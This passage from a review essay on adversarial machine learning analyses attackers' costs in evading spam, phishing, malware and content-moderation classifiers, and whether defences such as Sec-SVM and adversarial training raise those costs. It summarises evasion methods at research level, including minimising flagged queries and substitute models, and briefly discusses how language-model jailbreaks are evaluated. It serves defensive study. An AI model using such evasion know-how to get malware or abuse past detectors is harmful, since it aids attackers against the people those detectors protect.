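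Training with a separate budget for each record helped against both profit-seeking attackers and attackers with a fixed budget. On home loans, even a version designed only to prevent profits of $1 million or more reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. At the same accuracy, training with separate budgets left profit-seekers less utility than the equal-budget defence did, but neither method was consistently better against fixed-budget attackers.

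This is a problem for robust accuracy as a measure of security, whatever the units of the budget. Most defences against small perturbations use one ε for all inputs, as the equal-budget defence does. That defence measured its budget in dollars, which should have modelled the attacker better than any norm, but it still sometimes increased her profit.

The defender has to know what the attacker wants, what changes cost her, how much she can spend and how she values success, and Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They point out that a lower bound on prices is enough, since a classifier that withstands an attacker who pays $10 for a change will also withstand one who pays $20. But the lower the estimate, the more changes the defender has to defend against, which usually reduces accuracy.

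The attacker's gain may also vary. In a further test, the attacker could also raise the payment amount, at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. Training with separate budgets still helped, but aiming for a stricter limit on the attacker's profit no longer reliably improved protection.

### The cost of the search

Like the earlier cost functions, that of Kireev and colleagues leaves out the work of finding the change. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley and colleagues include one part of that work, computing time, in the attacker's budget:

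B = ‖δ‖p + θ · T

T is the time needed to compute the perturbation, and θ is how much the attacker minds waiting. Suppose one attack finds a perturbation of size 2 in 0.1 seconds and another finds one of size 1.5 in 1 second. If θ is 0, the second attack is better. If θ is 1, the first attack uses a budget of 2.1 and the second attack uses 2.5, so the first is better. The ranking reverses when θ is about 0.56.

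Sheatsley and colleagues took known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, all but eight of them new. They ran these on seven datasets, including phishing sites, network traffic, malware and images, with values of θ from 0 to 2. For each budget, they recorded the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced. They then ranked every attack by how closely its accuracy curve followed these minimums.

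No attack was the best at every budget. On handwritten digits, the L0 ranking changed considerably once time counted at all, the L2 ranking changed gradually as θ increased, and the L-infinity ranking hardly changed. Rankings also depended heavily on the target model. With time ignored and distance measured in L2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445th on one trained to resist perturbations. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of model she faces may have to try several attacks, and the formula doesn't count the failed ones.

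Adding time to distance also requires an exchange rate between them, and Sheatsley and colleagues had no data on what rate real attackers would accept. The time often costs very little money. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour, an extra second costs about a twentieth of a cent, far less than the 10-cent changes in the payment data. Computing time matters more to an attacker who must alter network traffic as it passes or process millions of inputs.

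### The cost of being noticed

Sheatsley and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model. An attacker who sees only the model's decisions has to learn by sending it inputs, and some of those inputs may get her into trouble.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, examine attacks of this kind that search for small perturbations. The first one needed over 100,000 queries to find them reliably, and later attacks cut the number by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Researchers compared these attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a filter that looks for forbidden content. A harmless picture costs the sender almost nothing, whereas one that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They propose

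cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" (Debenedetti et al., 2023) reports that existing attacks are flagged often. Its experiments on ImageNet photographs treated the original label as the one a filter would flag. In every case tested, at least half of the queries needed to reach a given distance received that label. The L2 attack that needed the fewest queries made 1,752, of which 953 were flagged.

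Debenedetti and colleagues then adapted several attacks to make fewer flagged queries at the price of more harmless ones. They tried one of these on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures that a similar detector had flagged. (The pictures came from ImageNet, to avoid collecting explicit material.)

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
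| Existing | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Adapted | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The existing attack uses fewer total queries. Under the formula, however, the adapted attack costs less once a flag adds more than about 0.9 times the cost of an ordinary query. The real ratio is probably far higher. Facebook's published rules restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from such rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

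They call this an educated guess. The number of accounts in the table is the number of flagged queries divided by seven, and they don't put a price on an account. A one-day restriction might only delay a patient attacker by a day. The detector they tested didn't penalise flagged queries, so they counted violations without observing any consequences.

Even so, under the formula, making the perturbation smaller can raise the attacker's cost. These attacks keep querying after their first success to bring the altered image closer to the original, and each further query risks another flag. An attacker who can tolerate a larger change should stop earlier. In the test on the commercial detector, the typical change was 32 brightness levels out of 255, which was noticeable but left the content intact. Someone who only wants to post the picture would gain little by shrinking the change further, and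 would lose more accounts to suspension.

The conflict was worse in L2. The adapted attack with the fewest flags made at least 350 times as many queries in total as the original, and Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that using such attacks against real systems may not be worthwhile. An attacker could instead compute the change on a substitute model, as Biggio et al. (2013) did, and send only the result to the real filter. That avoids flags during the search, but it succeeds less often, and labelling data to train the substitute may require flagged queries.

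Later work has revised these estimates both up and down. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the search to any ratio between the two costs, and its attacks have a lower total cost than the earlier ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. If so, the cost of a flag varies, because the hundredth may lead to an investigation that the first did not.

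### What attackers have been seen to do

These models describe what a rational attacker would do given the assumed prices, skills and goals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. Most attacks in this literature, including those of Biggio et al. (2013), rely on computing gradients. At a research seminar in the summer of 2022, several participants from industry had said that real attackers guess.

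Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, some 9,000 samples fell so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to check them. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found low-effort tricks that phishers have used for decades, and no sign of computed perturbations.

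They acknowledge that they can't prove a negative, and their choice of pages affected which attacks they could find. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, so its pages should be among those the detector was uncertain about. A maximum-confidence attack aims to go beyond that region, so the detector would pass its pages with high confidence and nobody would have reviewed them. The study is therefore better evidence against the presence of minimum-norm attackers than of the maximum-confidence attacker Biggio and Roli describe.

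The study also doesn't show that attackers ignore cost. Phishers who reuse old tricks are probably choosing the easiest method that works, much like someone who knocks down a stop sign instead of designing stickers for it. Nobody measured how far these pages were from the originals in any norm, so we can't tell from the study whether easy evasions also stayed close to the originals.

An anti-phishing contest in 2021 provides some evidence on labour. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries alone oversimplifies cost, because an attack that saves queries may take much more time. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms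 for finding perturbations.

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in a discussion they quote that computing an adversarial example "is not the expensive part" for a criminal business. The expensive part is another fixed cost, that of engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable signature.

Researchers rarely measure these costs and gains. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted only expenses and did not measure human effort.

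The classifier may also be only one of the obstacles. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, some of which didn't use machine learning, and the first layers were meant to stop attacks on a large scale. Most malicious activity never reached the deep-learning models, which were mainly in the last layer. The system didn't respond immediately, so an attacker might never learn which layer had stopped her. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. In such a system, the classifier's minimal adversarial cost is at most one part of the attacker's total cost.

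A phisher who gets through every layer still earns nothing if the victim isn't deceived. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most participants, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. A security test would count both kinds as successful evasions, though only the first is likely to make the phisher money. The old argument about spam therefore still partly holds for phishing, because a change that makes the page less convincing reduces the gain.

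*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and found the same gap between evasion and gain. It draws mainly on case studies collected by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to.

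*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder having used gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and doesn't report a new search, so this isn't new evidence. It does give reasons to expect the same behaviour in that field. An intruder normally can't see the deployed model or query it freely, but can easily make simple changes that need neither kind of access.

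Attackers have little reason to use elaborate methods while simple ones still work, so we can't tell from their current behavior how much effort or money they would put into evading a better detector.

### Gains and costs with language models

For language models, researchers have no agreed measure of cost or gain. They usually let attackers write whatever they like, so there is no common distance to plot a robustness curve against. Gain is also hard to measure. Rando and colleagues note that researchers often use a second language model to decide whether an attack has succeeded, and that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Someone who wanted working instructions for a weapon would gain nothing from such an answer. People without expertise also find it hard to judge whether instructions would work. Companies update many leading models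 without notice, so even a careful count of the attempts an attack needs may soon be out of date. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models generally seem harder to attack, but warn that without better evaluations nobody can tell how much of this is real progress.

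## Does resistance to small changes make attacks dearer?

A defender who doesn't know attackers' costs can still train a classifier to resist small changes. If every change costs the attacker something, needing more changes should cost her more. Researchers know how to make an attacker need more changes, at least for linear classifiers. It is less clear whether this raises her cost or leads her to switch to another kind of change.

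### Even weights and the dual norm

Training a linear classifier usually has two aims: few errors on the training data and small weights. The second aim, called regularisation, keeps the classifier from fitting accidents of the data. An SVM measures error by the hinge loss. For an input x with label y (+1 for malicious, −1 for legitimate), this is

loss = max(0, 1 − y · g(x))

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a regularised SVM is equivalent to an unregularised one whose training data an adversary has altered in the most harmful way. If her changes to all the training inputs add up to at most c in some norm Lp, then

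worst total loss = total loss on the original data + c · ‖w‖q

where ‖w‖q is the dual norm of the weights, which also gives the least distance to the boundary. The extra term arises because a perturbation δ can change the score by at most ‖δ‖p · ‖w‖q. The adversary gets the full effect by spending all of c on one input that the classifier already gets wrong. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, so there is always such an input.

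The budget c covers the whole training set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will withstand a change of size c to every message. But a defender can use the theorem to match the penalty to the attacker. For changes measured in the L1 norm, the suitable penalty is on the largest weight. Training then lowers that weight and the classifier relies more on other features, so the weights become more even.

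Suppose ten words have weights that total 5, and a message containing all of them scores 2. If one word has a weight of 2.5, removing it is enough to evade the filter. If every word has a weight of 0.5, removing four only lowers the score to 0, so the attacker has to remove a fifth.

In their study of spam and PDF malware, Demontis and colleagues measured how even the weights of a classifier with d features are:

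E = ‖w‖₁ / (d · ‖w‖∞)

E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 1/d if only one of the d features has any weight. On the PDF files, one classifier was harder to evade than the standard SVM even though its E was lower. The attacker could only add keywords, but E also counts the weights of keywords that she would have to remove to gain anything. Even weights therefore help only across the changes that she can make.

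### Two changes or fifteen

The best-known test of this approach is on Android malware. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, designed Sec-SVM, the hardened version of the DREBIN detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. It trains like an ordinary SVM, except that each weight must stay between fixed lower and upper limits.

The experiments used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and the 10,000 most informative features. Each of ten runs trained the detectors on 30,000 apps and tested them on about 67,000 others. The attacker knew the detector's weights and changed the most influential features first. She could add any feature but could remove only those that came from the app's code, because removing a permission, for example, would limit what the app can do.

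At a 1% false positive rate, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give a ratio of 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary detector.

They also give a reason to think that fifteen changes are harder to make than two. Adding features is usually safe, since an app can request permissions it never uses or contain code that never runs. Removing features is harder, because to hide a suspicious function call, the attacker has to encrypt it and decrypt it when the app runs, and one mistake can stop the app from working. Sec-SVM gave larger weights to signs of malware than to signs of harmlessness, so the best attack on it mostly removed features, whereas the best attack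 on the ordinary detector mostly added them. If removal is as difficult as they say, the difficulty of evasion rose by more than the number of changes suggests.

This is good evidence that the defence makes attacks harder for someone who edits apps feature by feature. But the experiment altered lists of features without building any apps, so it didn't measure how much work the edits would take or how often they would break an app.

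Pierazzi and colleagues did build the apps, and their software got malware past Sec-SVM in a minute or two by adding code from harmless apps, without having to remove anything. They note that an earlier tool for altering Android apps tended to fail after ten or so modifications, while evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average, so Sec-SVM would probably have stopped that tool. It forced attackers to put real work into better software, but they only have to do that work once.

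Sec-SVM also missed more unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test, the ordinary detector missed 622 and Sec-SVM missed 1,844. The makers of the additional 1,200 or so apps would have had to modify them to evade the ordinary detector, but they could evade Sec-SVM without changing anything.

### Cheap training examples

Another common way to harden a classifier is to train it on altered inputs. The easiest alterations to generate are norm-limited changes to the features, but these often don't correspond to anything an attacker could build. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android malware detectors on such examples. The retraining was less effective, or didn't help at all, against attacks that altered real apps. Retraining on one kind of real alteration sometimes protected against others.

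In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks in three applications. The realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms, altered traffic from hijacked computers without breaking the rules such traffic obeys, and modified working Windows malware. The training protected the network traffic detector effectively. It gave limited protection for text and none for malware, where adding more examples didn't help.

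They explain the difference by comparing the perturbations. Unrealistic examples helped when they moved inputs in similar directions to the real attack and about as far. In the malware case, they moved inputs in other directions and not nearly as far. A defender can't tell from the norm alone whether unrealistic examples resemble the real attack, because two perturbations of the same size can point in different directions.

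Defenders also need computing time to generate examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues took 0.002 seconds to generate an unrealistic malware example and 45 seconds to generate a realistic one. At those rates, a defender who needs a million examples could generate unrealistic ones in about half an hour on one machine, but realistic ones would take well over a year.

### Resistance that doesn't carry over

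Even if every perturbation is realistic, an attacker may prefer a kind that the defender didn't train against. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that a classifier sometimes can't resist two kinds at once. In their example, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. If a classifier relies on the strong feature, an attacker with a large enough L1 budget can fool it by changing that feature a lot. If it relies on the weak features instead, she can fool it by changing them all slightly, which takes only a small L-infinity budget. When the budgets allow both attacks, every classifier's error, averaged over the two kinds of perturbation, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

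Real data may be less unfavourable, so they also trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4 brightness levels. It classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L-infinity and an L1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L-infinity change and a small shift and rotation. Rotating a picture takes almost no effort or skill, so the defence did little to make attacks harder for someone free to do so.

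The network still did better than an undefended one, which scored zero against either choice of attack. Resistance carried over better in the other direction. A network trained against L1 changes kept an accuracy of 53.1% when the attacker could choose between L1 and L-infinity. Training on both kinds raised this to 61.1%, so a defender who knows which changes are easy for an attacker can prepare for several of them, with some loss of accuracy against each. The ensemble of trees that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened in L0 is the clearer example of a defence that made a model weaker than before in other norms.

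Recent networks still have this problem. In the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, the network that ranked first in the L-infinity norm ranked far lower in the other three norms.

Training against larger changes can cause the opposite error, where the model gives the same answer after a change that should alter it. Tramèr and colleagues also used a program to turn one digit into another by changing as few pixels as it could, typically about 25 of 784. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. On images where people's most common answer had changed, an undefended network's answer matched the new one 80% of the time. A network trained to resist L2 changes matched it only 27% of the time, and every other hardened network in the study also did worse than the undefended one.

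An attacker who can start from a legitimate input could exploit a filter's resistance to small changes. For example, she could copy a bank's real newsletter and change only the address behind one link. A filter trained to keep its label when a few characters change would have to pass her message. A defender can avoid this by training the filter to resist small changes only to malicious messages, since nobody gains by disguising a legitimate message as spam.

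For photographs, the risk that a defence ignores meaningful changes depends on its budget, the largest change it is trained to resist. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25 brightness levels reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and they suspect that defences trained for 32 levels already ignore too much. The standard budget is only 8 levels, but defenders who want to force attackers to make much larger changes can't simply keep raising it.

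### Putting prices into the training

Evenly spread weights are the wrong goal if some changes cost the attacker more than others. In the filter from the section on cost and distance, removing an exclamation mark costs the spammer 1, and removing a mention of the product costs her 10. The table compares three sets of weights with the same total, assuming her message scores 10 under each.

| Weights (exclamation marks, product mentions) | Least L1 change | Lowest cost |
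|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.64 and 6.36 | 1.57 | 15.7 |

Making the weights even increases the least L1 change by 14% but reduces the spammer's cost by 14%, because it makes exclamation marks count for more. The third filter, whose weights are proportional to the prices, looks the weakest in L1 but costs nearly five times as much to evade as the first. (Such weights may not separate spam from legitimate mail very well, which limits how far a defender can go.)

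Demontis and colleagues suggest giving larger weights to features that are harder to manipulate, if a defender can identify them. They think identifying such features may be very difficult and that treating all features alike may be the better choice in practice.

Chen and colleagues tried to use such knowledge in decision trees. A tree sorts inputs by testing at each branch whether a feature is below some threshold. Ordinary training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. When choosing a threshold, their method also accounts for how far an attacker could move each training example.

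1. Use the expert's cost ratings to set how far the attacker can raise or lower each feature.
2. For each possible threshold, find the examples close enough for her to push across it.
3. Assign each of these examples to whichever side makes the separation worse.
4. Choose the threshold that still separates the classes best.

In one illustration, the ordinary threshold classifies all six examples correctly, but an attacker can push two of them across it. Another threshold gets one example wrong, but the attacker can't push any of the others across. It therefore gets five out of six right with or without an attack, while the ordinary threshold gets four out of six right under attack.

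They tested the method on links posted on Twitter, with about 296,000 examples for training and 127,000 for testing. The 25 features describe the chain of redirections behind each link, the servers involved and the account that posted it. Spammers save money by putting many domains on a few servers that tolerate illegal content. Reducing the number of domains per server would mean renting more of these servers, so the researchers rated that change as expensive. They rated posting more hashtags as low-cost.

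For each model, a solver then searched for the lowest-cost evasion under four sets of feature costs. The table gives the average lowest cost under the first set, in which moving a feature across its whole range costs 1, 2 or 4, and changes rated high-cost are not allowed.

| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Average lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
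| L-infinity limit of 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, best of the five designed for this list | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, better accuracy | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |

The best of the models designed for this price list raised the attacker's cost by a factor of 10.6 compared with ordinary training. The more accurate cost-aware model also had higher accuracy and fewer false positives than the first norm-trained model, and it cost 13 to 30% more to attack across all four price lists. This is the main evidence that using the prices in training helps.

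But the norm-trained models also greatly raised the attacker's cost. The one with the widest limit raised it nearly 16-fold, more than any cost-aware model did, even though its training ignored prices. However, it would have wrongly flagged about 8,500 of the 71,070 harmless links in the test, compared with about 1,900 for the more accurate cost-aware model and 630 for the ordinary model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the prices, because the norm-trained models used an older training algorithm. Chen and colleagues ran both algorithms with an L-infinity limit on four other datasets, and the newer algorithm increased the minimum distance by an average of 25% for the same kind of trees. That could account for most of the cost-aware model's lead. Some of the gain over ordinary training may also come from flagging more links. Holding the false positive rate fixed, as Biggio et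 al. (2013) did, would have shown how much of the gain remained.

Preparing for larger changes didn't always help either. In the series that produced the 10.6-fold gain, the attacker's cost fell from 0.106 to 0.034 when the researchers widened the allowed change to the cheapest features from 12% of their range to 32%, and widened the others in proportion. These costs are in units the researchers chose, so a defender couldn't work out from even a reliable tenfold increase how much money a spammer would have to spend.

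### Dearer attacks or different attacks

An attacker will use the cheapest method available to her, so a defence can raise her costs only to the price of her next-cheapest method. In a made-up example, a malware author edits apps by hand at $1 per change, and a hardened detector forces her to make fifteen changes per app instead of two. If she has no other method, her cost per app rises from $2 to $15. But suppose she can also buy software for $30,000 that makes any number of changes automatically. If she has 10,000 apps to disguise, the software costs $3 per app, so the defence adds only $1. If she has 100 apps, the software costs $300 per app, so she keeps editing by hand for $15. The same defence can therefore deter a small operation but hardly affect a large one.

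A norm-based defence is most likely to raise an attacker's real costs when she has to repeat a costly action and the norm counts the repetitions. This is true of a spammer who loses sales with each word she alters, if she has one message to send and the filter doesn't leave her cheaper words to change. The Twitter results suggest that the norm doesn't have to match the attacker's costs exactly, since training that ignored those costs still made the cheapest evasion much more expensive.

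The defence mostly redirects the attacker if an easy change exceeds the norm bound, as when a photograph is rotated or a line is drawn across a digit. It also adds little cost if the attacker can automate the extra changes, or if one cheap feature is still enough to evade detection, as the free certificate was for phishers. Hardening can lower the attacker's cost if it makes the classifier miss more unaltered attacks or rely more on features that are easy to change. Kireev and colleagues found a related failure, in which a defence with the same dollar budget for every loan sometimes increased the attacker's profit.

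None of these experiments measured what attackers spend. A company could find out more by estimating how many accounts, servers and attempts attackers use per successful evasion, before and after it deploys a hardened classifier. It could also track what criminals charge one another for getting past the filter. It would need to hold the false positive rate constant and follow a similar service that kept its old classifier, because these figures also change for other reasons.

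The record should cover months, since attackers may spend heavily at first on finding a new method and little afterwards. The defence would have made attacks more expensive if the price per evasion stayed higher than on the other service. If the price rose briefly and then fell back while attackers switched to altering other features, the defence would only have redirected them. The company should also count total attempts, because an attacker who gives up drops out of the spending figures.

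A smaller test would be much easier to arrange. Researchers could repeat the paid-tester experiment proposed earlier, randomly assigning each tester to the ordinary Android detector or to Sec-SVM, to find out whether needing fifteen changes instead of two makes the work take longer.
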